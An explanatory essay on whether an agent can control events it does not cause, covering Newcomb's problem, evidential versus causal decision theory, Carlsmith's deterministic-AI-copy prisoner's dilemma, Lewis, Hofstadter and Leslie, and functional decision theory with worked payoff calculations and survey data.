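# Can an agent control events it has no causal link to, such as the past?

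## The question, Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

Acausal control is a relation between a choice and an event that the choice does not cause. The event may be too far away to be influenced, or it may have happened before the choice, but it matches the choice so reliably that the chooser seems to determine it. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and is related to the older debate about free will. Philosophers disagree about whether the relation counts as control and whether a rational person should act on it.

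Suppose a waiter who has served you for years predicted last night whether you would order tea or coffee this morning, wrote his prediction on a card, and sealed it in an envelope. He is rarely wrong. Your friend has bet that the card says "tea". Does your friend's bet give you a reason to order tea?

Your order this morning does not cause what the waiter wrote on the card last night. The two match because both come from your habits, which the waiter has watched for years and which still influence what you order. Correlations with a common cause are everywhere, and most of them give nobody any control. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the needle of a barometer and also brings on a storm. The needle is therefore good evidence about the weather, but pushing it down with a finger does not bring rain.

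Defenders of acausal control think that some cases differ from the barometer. In their sense, a choice settles an event when the act is up to you and the facts of the case allow only one outcome of the event for each act open to you. Suppose the waiter cannot be wrong. Then if you order tea, the card has read "tea" since last night, and if you order coffee, it has read "coffee" since last night. Moving the barometer's needle with your finger breaks its link to the pressure, but choosing doesn't break the link between your order and the card, because the waiter forecast your whole choice, including any second thoughts. Opponents accept these facts but deny that they amount to control. They think your order is only evidence of what the card says, as the needle's position is only evidence of a storm. If the waiter is merely reliable, your order makes the card's wording likely rather than certain,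 and the claim that you settled it is correspondingly weaker.

### Changing the past and settling it

Neither side thinks that you can change the past. A thing changes when it is one way first and another way later, as when a wall is white on Monday and green on Friday. Midnight happened only once, with one inscription on the card, so your order cannot make the card read "coffee" at midnight and then "tea" at that same midnight.

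You can't change the future in this sense either. If you are going to order tea, ordering it doesn't replace a future in which you order coffee. Ordinary action makes the future what it was going to be, and people call that control. The dispute is whether you can control the past in a similar way, so that you settle what was written on the card all along by ordering tea.

Every later case requires an agent who has a choice to make even though the past fixes what they will do. Soft determinism allows for this, because it holds that the past and the laws of nature fix what you will do and that you still choose freely. Soft determinists typically say you choose freely when you weigh the options, nobody forces you, and you do what the weighing favours. Compatibilism, the better-known term, is the weaker claim that determinism and free choice could both hold, whether or not determinism is true.

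The view combines determinism with free choice, and both matter here. Without determinism, nothing guarantees that a forecast or a copy will match you, so a perfect match would be luck. Free choice matters because if nobody could choose freely, there would be nobody to advise about what to do.

According to a well-known argument, the two halves of soft determinism are incompatible. If the past and the laws of nature permit only one act, you could do otherwise only if you could make the past or the laws otherwise. You can't do that, so you are not free. A soft determinist has to reject some step. Some defenders of acausal control reject the premise that you can't make the past otherwise, and run the argument backwards. They argue that you are free to choose either act and only one of them is compatible with the past, so in some sense it is up to you which past there was. Many readers will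 see this as a good reason to give up soft determinism, but a soft determinist already holds that you control part of the future, which under determinism was always just as fixed as the past.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the case that made the subject famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Spencer gives the standard set-up in *Newcomb's Problem*. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor you know to be very reliable forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it had forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it had forecast that you would take both.

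| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one. The contents are already in place, so the extra $1,000 seems free. But with a reliable predictor, nearly everyone ends up in the top left cell, where they take one box and get $1,000,000, or the bottom right, where they take both and get $1,000. Nozick reported that people split about evenly between the two choices, and that almost everyone thought the right choice was obvious.

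The set-up is fantastical, but Spencer notes that realistic problems of the same form might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

### Two rules

The two readings of the table correspond to two general rules. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, given everything that choice is evidence for. It gives each act a value V:

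V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

A is an act, here taking one box or taking both. S is a possible state of the world, here "the opaque box is full" or "the opaque box is empty". P(S | A) is the probability you give to S on learning that you do A, which equals your probability for A and S together divided by your probability for A. u(A, S) is the value to you of doing A when S holds, which we can measure in dollars here if we assume that each dollar matters as much as the next. Σ means that you calculate the product for every state and add the results.

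Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best, holding fixed your beliefs about whatever the act does not cause. Its value U looks almost the same:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the things you care about depend causally on your present acts. P(K) is the probability you assign to K, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses. In the first, the box is full, so taking it alone yields $1,000,000 and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. In the second, the box is empty, so taking it alone yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000.

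EDT and CDT differ only in the probability they use. EDT uses P(S | A), which may differ from one act to another. CDT uses P(K), which is not conditional on the act and so is the same for every act. This difference reflects two readings of "if I took one box". Under EDT, you treat taking one box as news and revise your whole picture of the world to fit it. Under CDT, you suppose that you take one box but that the past stays as it was until just before the act. Philosophers call this second reading a non-backtracking counterfactual.

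Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. For EDT the sums are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000.

The predictor need not be anything like that good. Write q for the accuracy. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000. Both boxes are worth (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One box comes out ahead when

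q × $1,000,000 > $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

and so when q × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, which gives q > 0.5005. Anything above 50.05% will do, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With a long-dead predictor who was right four times in five, EDT still puts one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure sum. All that matters is whether your probability that the box is full, given that you take one box, exceeds your probability that it is full, given that you take both, by more than one part in a thousand.

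For CDT, write p for your probability that the opaque box is full. Then:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtract one line from the other and p disappears. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more whether you think the box certainly full, certainly empty or anything in between. The 99% accuracy enters only through p, since what you expect to do affects what you think the predictor foresaw. If you are sure that you will take both boxes, p is 0.01, and CDT values one box at $10,000 and both at $11,000. If you are sure that you will take one, p is 0.99, and the values are $990,000 and $991,000. If you have no idea, p is 0.5, and they are $500,000 and $501,000. You may revise p as often as you like while you deliberate, and the recommendation never moves. (In some other problems revision of this kind sends CDT's recommendation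 back and forth.)

This reasoning is called causal dominance. If one act is better whatever is true of the things you can't causally influence, you should choose it. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to be richer would tell you to take both boxes, because whatever she saw, taking both would leave you $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one. You know this without asking her, and it seems perverse to refuse advice that you know a better-informed friend would give.

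An obvious objection to CDT is that people who follow it leave with $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor gave the two groups different boxes to choose from. Those who took both almost always faced an empty opaque box and got as much as they could, while those who took one almost always faced a full one and gave up an extra $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards a kind of irrationality, so the one-boxers' larger winnings don't show how to choose once the boxes are in place.

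This answer is good, but it does not meet every complaint. An agent who is sure of taking both boxes values taking one box at $10,000, by CDT's calculation. Yet the same agent believes that people who take one box get $990,000 on average. CDT reaches $10,000 by holding fixed the agent's beliefs about what is in the box and varying only the act, so the figure is not a forecast of what the agent would get if they turned out to have taken one box. The two theories differ on whether this is the right way to compare acts or a way of ignoring evidence the agent has. Newcomb's problem does not settle the matter, since each side can explain the whole table in its own terms.

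### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed professional philosophers on the problem in 2009 and again in 2020. The 2009 question, as worded in *The Survey questions*, was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could "Accept" or "Lean toward" either answer, or pick one of ten further responses, which the organisers grouped as "other".

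Of the 931 philosophers in the main group, PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* put 292 (31.4%) under "Accept or lean toward: two boxes", 198 (21.3%) under "Accept or lean toward: one box", and 441 (47.4%) under "other". Most of the "other" group took no position: 219 were insufficiently familiar with the issue, 124 were agnostic or undecided, and 44 skipped the question. Another 19 found the question too unclear to answer, and 15 thought there was no fact of the matter. Of the remaining 20, six accepted another alternative, five rejected both answers, three accepted both, one took an intermediate view, and five chose an option labelled "other". Excluding those who skipped the question or were insufficiently familiar with the issue, two boxes led one box by about 44% to 30%.

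The 2020 survey drew on a wider population and reported its figures differently. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* excludes 714 of the 1,785 respondents, who skipped the question or were insufficiently familiar with it. Among the other 1,071, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.81% were counted as "other", with no further breakdown. These figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could now endorse both answers. Respondents who endorsed only two boxes made up 38.47% and those who endorsed only one box made up 30.72%, which leaves the same 30.81%. So "other" in 2020 includes people who endorsed both answers, and no longer includes those who did not know the problem.

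PhilPapers warns against comparing these results directly with those of 2009. When the organisers included only comparable departments and counted the 2020 answers as they had in 2009, 31.2% favoured two boxes and 20.1% one box, so opinion had hardly changed in eleven years. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes more than other philosophers did. On free will, 59.16% of the 2020 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that an agent can be both determined and free.

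Survey results do not show which choice is right. Specialists may lean towards taking both boxes because they understand the problem better, or because their training starts from causal dominance, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It is best to start with the strictest match, an exact deterministic copy of the agent, and ask what exerts the control in that case. The next questions are whether the answer extends to looser correlations and how a predictor gets its forecasts. A harder question is why a past that determines your act does not ordinarily count as a prediction of it. We need to answer these questions before we can say what you may hold fixed when you bet on such a past, and whether causal decision theory (CDT) needs repair.

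## Start with the clearest case: an exact deterministic copy

Human forecasters make mistakes and people who think alike sometimes disagree, so the clearest test of acausal control needs a match that cannot fail. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, supplies one. You are a deterministic AI system, a program whose every step follows from its code, its stored state and its inputs. You want money for yourself and care nothing for copies of yourself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it a great distance away, and run both programs in simulated rooms with identical contents, down to the whiteboard and the markers. You and the copy then face the same choice. Each of you can cooperate, which sends the other $1,000,000, or defect, which takes $1,000 for yourself. Your own winnings are:

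| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

No signal from either choice can affect the other. The rooms are so far apart that light leaving yours as you choose reaches the copy's only after the copy has chosen, and the same holds in the other direction.

The two choices must nevertheless agree. Write s for a program's state, i for its input, and F for the rule that takes it from one step to the next:

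s(n + 1) = F(s(n), i(n))

Both programs start in the same state and receive the same first input, so they are in the same state after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. The argument requires only two computers that run without malfunction, not an atom-for-atom duplicate of a body or determinism in fundamental physics.

Suppose you want a particular sentence to appear on the copy's whiteboard. If you write it on yours, you will find it on both when the two of you meet afterwards. Now suppose someone offers you $10 million to make the boards differ. Any trick you try is something the program does, so the copy tries it too. If you change your mind at the last second, or resolve to write the opposite of whatever comes naturally, the copy does the same. Flipping a coin won't help, because the coin is part of the simulated room and the copy's coin lands the same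 way up. Real randomness from outside the simulation could make the boards differ, but then your inputs would differ too, and this would be another case.

Under CDT, you should defect. The payoffs and the arithmetic are the same as in Newcomb's problem. If you think there is a 1% chance that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, or $11,000.

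Carlsmith objects that nobody in this position should expect these sums. If you cooperate, so does the copy, and you get $1,000,000. If you defect, you get $1,000. Once you suppose that you have acted one way or the other, you have no uncertainty left about the copy. It doesn't matter that nobody ever receives $11,000, since an expected value need not be a possible payout (the average roll of a die is 3.5). An agent who is sure of defecting can cut the 1% to zero, which corrects the figure for defecting to $1,000. But the figure for cooperating then falls to $0, even further from the $1,000,000 that a cooperator would receive.

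Nobody in the twin case rewards irrationality, so defenders of CDT can't object, as they could in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrational people. Carlsmith's argument is about the choice itself, and you could make it equally well before or after the copying. He denies that he is recommending a promise made in advance or a character that would be useful to have.

### Monday's state and Friday's choice

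Carlsmith extends the argument from a distant copy to the past by supposing that the authorities copied you on Monday and that you choose on Friday. Monday's stored state, the program and Friday's inputs together determine one choice, even if nobody has worked out what it is. On Friday you are partway through the run that started from that state. Whether you cooperate or defect, it was true all along that Monday's state would lead to that choice.

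Carlsmith proposes checking this after you choose by finding a copy of Monday's state that has been stored since Monday somewhere you couldn't have tampered with it. If you run it on the same inputs, you will see it make the choice you made. In Carlsmith's sense, your choice has settled what the stored file was always going to produce, without altering the file.

A sceptic might answer that this is hardly an event in the past. "This program, on these inputs, cooperates" looks like a piece of mathematics, which has no date. But it is easy to give it one. Let someone run the stored state on Wednesday with the inputs planned for Friday, and put $1,000,000 in a box on Thursday if it cooperates. The filling of the box is an ordinary event with a date, and it matches what you do the next day. (Arif Ahmed's bets on the past, which need a discussion of their own, dispense with the copy and stake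 money directly on the earlier state of the world.)

### Lewis, Hofstadter and Leslie

Wednesday's run turns the twin case into Newcomb's problem. The link between the two long predates Carlsmith's essay. Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, treated the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are the same problem.

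Lewis uses the same payoffs as Carlsmith. You can take $1,000. You also receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own $1,000, and nothing you do now affects whether you receive it. In Newcomb's problem, you receive the $1,000,000 if and only if someone predicts that you will leave your $1,000. Lewis then removes everything inessential from the idea of a prediction. It doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about you either, since a process whose outcome would justify a forecast is enough. The best such process is to build a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's decision serves as the prediction.

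If Lewis is right, nobody can consistently take one box because the predictor is reliable and then defect against an equally reliable replica. Lewis himself favoured taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the prisoners were. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2004) starts from Lewis's result and also favours two boxes when the game is played once, but one box when it repeats indefinitely. In a repeated game, what you do now can influence how others treat you later, so this exception does not concede acausal control.

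Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, took the opposite view. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to reply with C for cooperate or D for defect, and that choice would be their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

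Hofstadter hoped all the players would cooperate. He reasoned that if logic determines an answer, every rational player will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The only possible outcomes are then that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player earns more if everyone cooperates. He called players superrational if they take into account that they belong to a group of players who reason this way. On his view, you should cooperate even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 learns what the other children's envelopes probably contain, but doesn't suppose that the correction changed their answers.

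Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Sidney Nagel told Hofstadter that he had lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but couldn't justify it because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Of the six who cooperated, one had tossed a coin and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that clever people will all make the same choice.

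The result doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which is about ideal reasoners. But the comparison with arithmetic also supports his opponents. A child can't make 49 the right answer by preferring a world in which everybody gets 49. If defection is rational, all ideal reasoners defect and earn $19, however much they would have liked $57. Hofstadter partly accepts this when he says that the players work out an answer rather than really choosing one. An exact copy avoids this difficulty because the two programs' choices match as a result of their identical code, whether they reason well or badly.

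In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines walking up to what looks like a gigantic mirror, touching it and feeling flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and his double stands on the far side. When Leslie throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too, and two birds die. Leslie doesn't cause the second death, since the double's own arm throws the second stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own. He calls this quasi-causation and insists that it is more than having good evidence about the double, because if he throws, the double throws, whatever anyone believes.

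Leslie also applied the idea to past events. A professor has a computer model of you that runs faster than you do, and he leaves the opaque box empty if the model takes both boxes. By taking both boxes, you ensure that the model did so earlier, even though no influence travels into the past. The model's choice then leads to the empty box by ordinary causes.

Leslie argues against dominance reasoning by replacing the replica with an actor who tries to imitate you and almost always succeeds. Your act now causes his. You could still draw up the four-cell table, and defecting would still give you the better outcome in each column, but defecting for that reason would be foolish. Causalists can agree, because they apply dominance only when the columns are outside your causal influence. The example shows that the columns must be independent of your act in some way, but it leaves open whether causal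 independence is enough, which is the point at issue.

### Is the match a kind of control?

Copying gave both programs the same code and the same state, so their agreement has a common cause, just as a barometer's fall and a storm do. One could therefore object that if the barometer and the storm are merely correlated, the programs are too, and neither controls the other. Leslie replies that quasi-causation is compatible with a common cause. The common cause produces each double's act through that double's decision, and each can be sure what the other will do because they are so similar.

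Leslie adds that you may ensure what your replica does, but not the shared factors that made you alike. Suppose a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them a disease. Your decision to smoke doesn't ensure, even imperfectly, that your identical twin will develop the disease. By this rule, you could settle what Monday's stored state does when someone runs it, but not what that state was on Monday. Leslie therefore allows less than Carlsmith, who says that in some sense you are free to choose the past. For exact copies, the limit is hard to defend. If the program and inputs are the same, any Monday state that leads to cooperation must differ from any that leads to defection. Your cooperation therefore guarantees that Monday's state was one that leads to cooperation, just as firmly as it guarantees that the copy cooperates.

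The common-cause objection is stronger when something outside your program sets your action. Suppose your program is about to defect, and an engineer reaches into your machine and forces the "cooperate" button down. The copy's program runs undisturbed, and the copy defects. So your action matches the copy's whenever your program chooses it, but the two can differ when something else presses your button. Many philosophers test for causation by asking what would follow if something from outside set the supposed cause, and by that test your press doesn't influence the copy's. Defenders of acausal control accept this result but reply that you are not the engineer. You press a button only when your program leads you to, and whatever leads your program to that choice leads the copy's program to it too. The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge an act as an outside interference with your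 program or as something your program produces.

Determinism raises a different worry. Suppose that both of you have defected and you say afterwards, "If I had cooperated, the copy would have cooperated too, and I would have $1,000,000." But it is a mathematical fact that the program defects on these inputs. Supposing that it cooperated is therefore a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including "If I had cooperated, the copy would still have defected, and I would have nothing." Defenders of cooperation exclude the cells of the table in which the copies differ, because those outcomes are impossible. An objector can ask why they keep both of the remaining cells, when the program makes only one of them possible.

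Part of the reply is that this objection would rule out all deliberation in a deterministic world. In such a world, CDT also compares acts when only one of them is compatible with the past, and so does anyone who decides not to step in front of a bus. Soft determinists hold that both acts are still real options.

While you are deciding, you don't yet know what your program will do, so "we both cooperate" and "we both defect" are each consistent with what you know. But you do know the description of the case, which rules out "I defect and the copy cooperates." This answers the question about the table. Once you know that you defected, what would have happened if you had cooperated is a further question, and the answer depends on what we imagine changing. The copy also cooperates if we imagine a different program in both machines, but it still defects if we imagine a slight breach of the laws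 of nature in your machine alone.

The supposition also doesn't have to be a mathematical falsehood. Functional decision theory evaluates an agent's decision procedure rather than a single act. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. This supposition is coherent, because such agents could exist. But Schwarz still counts cooperating with a twin among the theory's "insane recommendations", so one can understand the supposition and still think it is the wrong one to act on.

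Some people doubt that this is control because it runs equally in both directions. Suppose you write "Hello from your copy" on your board, step back, and read it. Carlsmith says that you have both sent and received the message, and that you were also alone, writing to yourself. Control runs only one way between a puppeteer and a puppet, but each copy has an equal claim to be the one in control.

Leslie accepts that quasi-causation is reciprocal and argues that nothing absurd follows. If a million identical voters each ensure that all the others vote, the party still gets only a million votes. The copies also keep their freedom, unlike puppets, because they decide alike and neither ever forces the other to do something it has decided against. Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, avoids the puzzle by saying that "you" refers to both copies. On this reading, neither copy controls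 the other, and a procedure they share governs both.

These replies show that a two-way relation can still matter to a decision. They give less support for calling the relation "control", a word we ordinarily use for one thing directing another. It is safer to say that each copy settles what the other does. Leslie accepts a hard consequence of treating this relation as seriously as causation. In his symmetrical universe, a murderer who causes one death makes two certain, and Leslie finds no strong reason to treat responsibility for the second as wholly different morally from responsibility for the first.

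### The case for defecting

Pressing "defect" gives you $1,000, while pressing "cooperate" gives you nothing and sends $1,000,000 to a program you care nothing about. Any million you receive comes from a button in another room, pressed by someone your choice can't causally affect. So the only effect of cooperating on your own wealth is that you forgo $1,000.

Lewis held that this reasoning applies however certain the prisoners are that they will decide alike. Each gets the other's gift or doesn't, regardless of what he does himself, so defecting leaves him better off than cooperating would have. Being certain of the match makes your choice perfect evidence of the other prisoner's choice without giving you any way to affect it. If you have no influence over a copy that agrees with you 60% of the time, the causalist sees no reason why you would have any over a copy that agrees 100% of the time.

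Two causalist copies leave with $1,000 each, while two cooperative copies leave with $1,000,000 each. The causalist replies, much as in Newcomb's problem, that each cooperative copy had a more generous partner and would have been $1,000 richer if it had also taken its own $1,000.

Carlsmith would say that this argument relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Someone who thinks "even if the copy cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering a case in which the two programs differ, which the set-up rules out. Soares locates the mistake in the payoff table, which includes two impossible cells. Without them, the choice is between $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so even someone who refuses ever to pick a dominated act should cooperate. This is plainly right as a point about forecasting. Hofstadter's letter invited his friends to hope to be the only defector, which makes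 sense among twenty people who may choose differently. But an exact copy will make the same choice, so anyone who defects in the hope of $1,001,000 has misunderstood the case.

But a careful causalist also expects the copies to match, and uses the cells where they differ only to say what an act would bring about. We often talk about unrealised acts this way. "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" can be true in a deterministic world, although the past ruled out my dropping it. To evaluate it, we keep the past as it was and suppose a small miracle just before the hand opens. If we suppose a similar miracle just before one program chooses, the other program, light years away, carries on as before. On this view, the advocate of cooperation is wrong to claim that a distant machine would have behaved differently if you had. In his exchange with Soares about a related problem, Carlsmith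 imagines an objector who thinks it worse to say false things about what would happen than to say strange things about what is rational. Soares agrees that this is a valid objection to his actual position. The causalist can therefore accept that you won't defect while the copy cooperates, and still use that cell to show that taking the $1,000 would have cost you nothing if the copy had cooperated.

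## Decide what does the controlling: the act, the procedure or the policy

People who would cooperate with an exact copy give different reasons for it. Some say that your act is evidence of the copy's act, so cooperating gives you better news about what the copy does. Others say that you and the copy run the same decision procedure, so you should pick the output you would like that procedure to have wherever it runs. A third group appeals to a policy, a rule fixed in advance for what to do in each situation. They say that before anyone made the copy, you would have been wise to adopt a policy of cooperating with copies, and that you should now follow it. All three reasons lead you to cooperate with an exact copy, but in other cases they lead to different choices.

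### The act as evidence

The evidential reason is the simplest because it needs no theory of why two acts match. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) think the lack of such a theory is its flaw, and they use a letter about termites as their example.

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether you would pay her $1,000 if she sent you a certain letter. She sends it only if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you would pay. The letter explains all this, and her forecasts are never wrong. You receive the letter. Should you pay?

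If you pay, it follows that you have no termites and lose only $1,000, whereas if you refuse, it follows that you have them and lose $1,000,000. EDT recommends paying because it is far better news.

Now suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare people who would pay with people who would refuse. Refusers get the letter only when they have termites, and they never hand over any money. Payers get it only when their houses are sound, and then they pay. Their expected losses are:

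Refusers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Payers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Termites infest 1% of the houses in both groups. The payers spend an average of $990 more, and their only gain is that any letter they receive means their house has no termites.

An evidentialist can answer that you should compare only people who have received the letter, since you are one of them. Among those people, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. This is true because the predictor wrote only to refusers with termites and payers without them. But her letters didn't affect who had termites. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the forecast determines whether there is money in the box.

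The letter is also a problem for the idea that a choice settles an event when the facts of the case allow only one outcome for each act open to you. Once you have the letter, the facts allow termites only if you refuse to pay, so paying would settle that your house is sound, which is hard to believe. The mistake is to count the letter's arrival among the fixed facts, because the way you decide helped to determine whether it arrived. If you leave the letter out, you could have termites or not, whichever act you choose. Defenders of acausal control therefore need a rule about what to hold fixed. They also have to explain why the rule should treat the contents of the opaque box differently from the termites, since a causalist will hold both equally fixed.

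### The output of a shared procedure

The procedure account offers such a rule. Gary Drescher gave an early version in *Good and Real* (2006), arguing that an act can be a means to a goal without causing it, if the goal would come about when you acted that way. This leaves open how to work out what would come about. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed using a modified version of a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows stand for direct influences.

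He begins with two calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected the complete physical state of both machines, but you haven't worked out the answer. Someone trustworthy tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely.

In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from the factory to each machine and from each machine to its display. Once you know the state of the machines, seeing one display should give you no further evidence about the other. If you give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each display, you would therefore give a 25% chance to the display in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you know that the displays will agree. Yudkowsky observes that you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if they differ in this way.

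To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the computation's output, with an arrow to each display. You don't know the output, but seeing either display tells you what it is. He denies that this commits him to an abstract number that acts on the displays. The node represents your uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have, which behaves much like uncertainty about a common cause. Someone who immediately saw every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need the node.

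Yudkowsky then treats your decision in the same way. Your choice is the output of a computation, so he gives that output its own node, with arrows to the things in the world that depend on it. Functional decision theory (FDT) developed from this proposal, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. An FDT agent asks which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

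In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, a single node represents the procedure's output, with arrows to your act and to the predictor's forecast. An arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and arrows run from the contents and from your act to your winnings.

A CDT agent sets the node for the act. Setting a node means giving it a value from outside, erasing the arrows leading into it, and recalculating only what lies downstream. This erases the arrow from the procedure to your act, so the forecast stays the same and taking both boxes wins you an extra $1,000. An FDT agent instead sets the node for the procedure's output. Both arrows out of that node remain, so your act and the forecast change together. If you set the output to "one box", you take one box and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. If you set it to "both boxes", you take both and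 the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, for an expected $11,000. EDT gives the same figures.

In the copy case, the arrows run from the shared output to both your act and the copy's act, so setting the output to "cooperate" makes both of you cooperate.

The termite letter needs a different graph. One arrow runs from your procedure's output to your payment and another to the predictor's forecast. The forecast and the termites each have an arrow to the letter, but no arrow leads from your procedure to the termites. Setting the output to "pay" therefore changes whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested, so an FDT agent refuses to pay.

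A CDT agent also refuses to pay, but she and the FDT agent disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose each has received the letter and has termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites and would be $1,000 poorer. In that case, a predictor who never fails would have failed. The FDT agent thinks that if she were going to pay, she would never have received the letter.

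Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that these arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function, even if humans invented one and aliens invented the other. Causal dependence is a special case, but mere correlation doesn't qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

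### A formal version

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the three theories into a single notation. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a second node that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. For your decision D, this second node is your decision rule, R. Let U be your payoff, O what you have observed, and E an expected value. The agent then picks the act d, or the rule r, for which the relevant quantity is highest:

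EDT: E[U | D = d, O]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision procedure, R, influences both the act and the forecast. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the act is evidence about R, and therefore about the forecast. Causal decision theory (CDT) applies the "do" operator, which sets a node's value, to the act. This cuts the act's link to R, so the act is no longer evidence about the forecast. Functional decision theory (FDT) applies the operator to R instead, so setting it affects both the act and the forecast.

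With a twin, though, it is unclear what setting R involves. It could mean changing the program on your own machine after it has been compiled from the shared source code. That leaves the twin's program unchanged, so you should defect. Or it could mean changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin's rule along with yours, so you should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues describe the first as physical causation and the second as logical causation. Choosing a rule rather than an act therefore makes twins cooperate only if they also treat the rule as shared, and a causalist has no reason to grant that.

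### How much of you has to run twice?

In his notes on Carlsmith's essay, Soares applied the procedure account to it. For a distant whiteboard to show whatever you happen to draw on yours, you need a copy of your whole mind. Cooperation requires only a second instance of the procedure that decides the problem in front of you, which is much smaller than a mind. A predictor might have no idea what you would draw and still work out that you will take one box.

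Soares also differs from Carlsmith on controlling the past. He thinks a procedure controls what comes after each of its instances, in the ordinary forward direction, but nothing that came before the earliest one. In the earlier example, your procedure ran on Wednesday and again on Friday, and someone filled the box on Thursday, after the first run. By Soares's rule, your choice on Friday doesn't control what the stored state was on Monday, before anyone had run it on this problem. This is close to Leslie's limit, and it makes acausal control much less strange.

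Crediting the procedure with control also makes it less clear that *you* have any. Soares imagines that you check whether 7 divides 1,331 to decide on a bet. Later he checks whether 1,331 is prime, and divides by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation was responsible for your bet. In the same way, he says, a person is a longer calculation than the procedure they follow, and the procedure, rather than the person, is responsible for filling the box. Carlsmith replied that he could still feel a sense of control over a good predictor of his choices. Both accepted that they disagreed partly about how to use the word "you".

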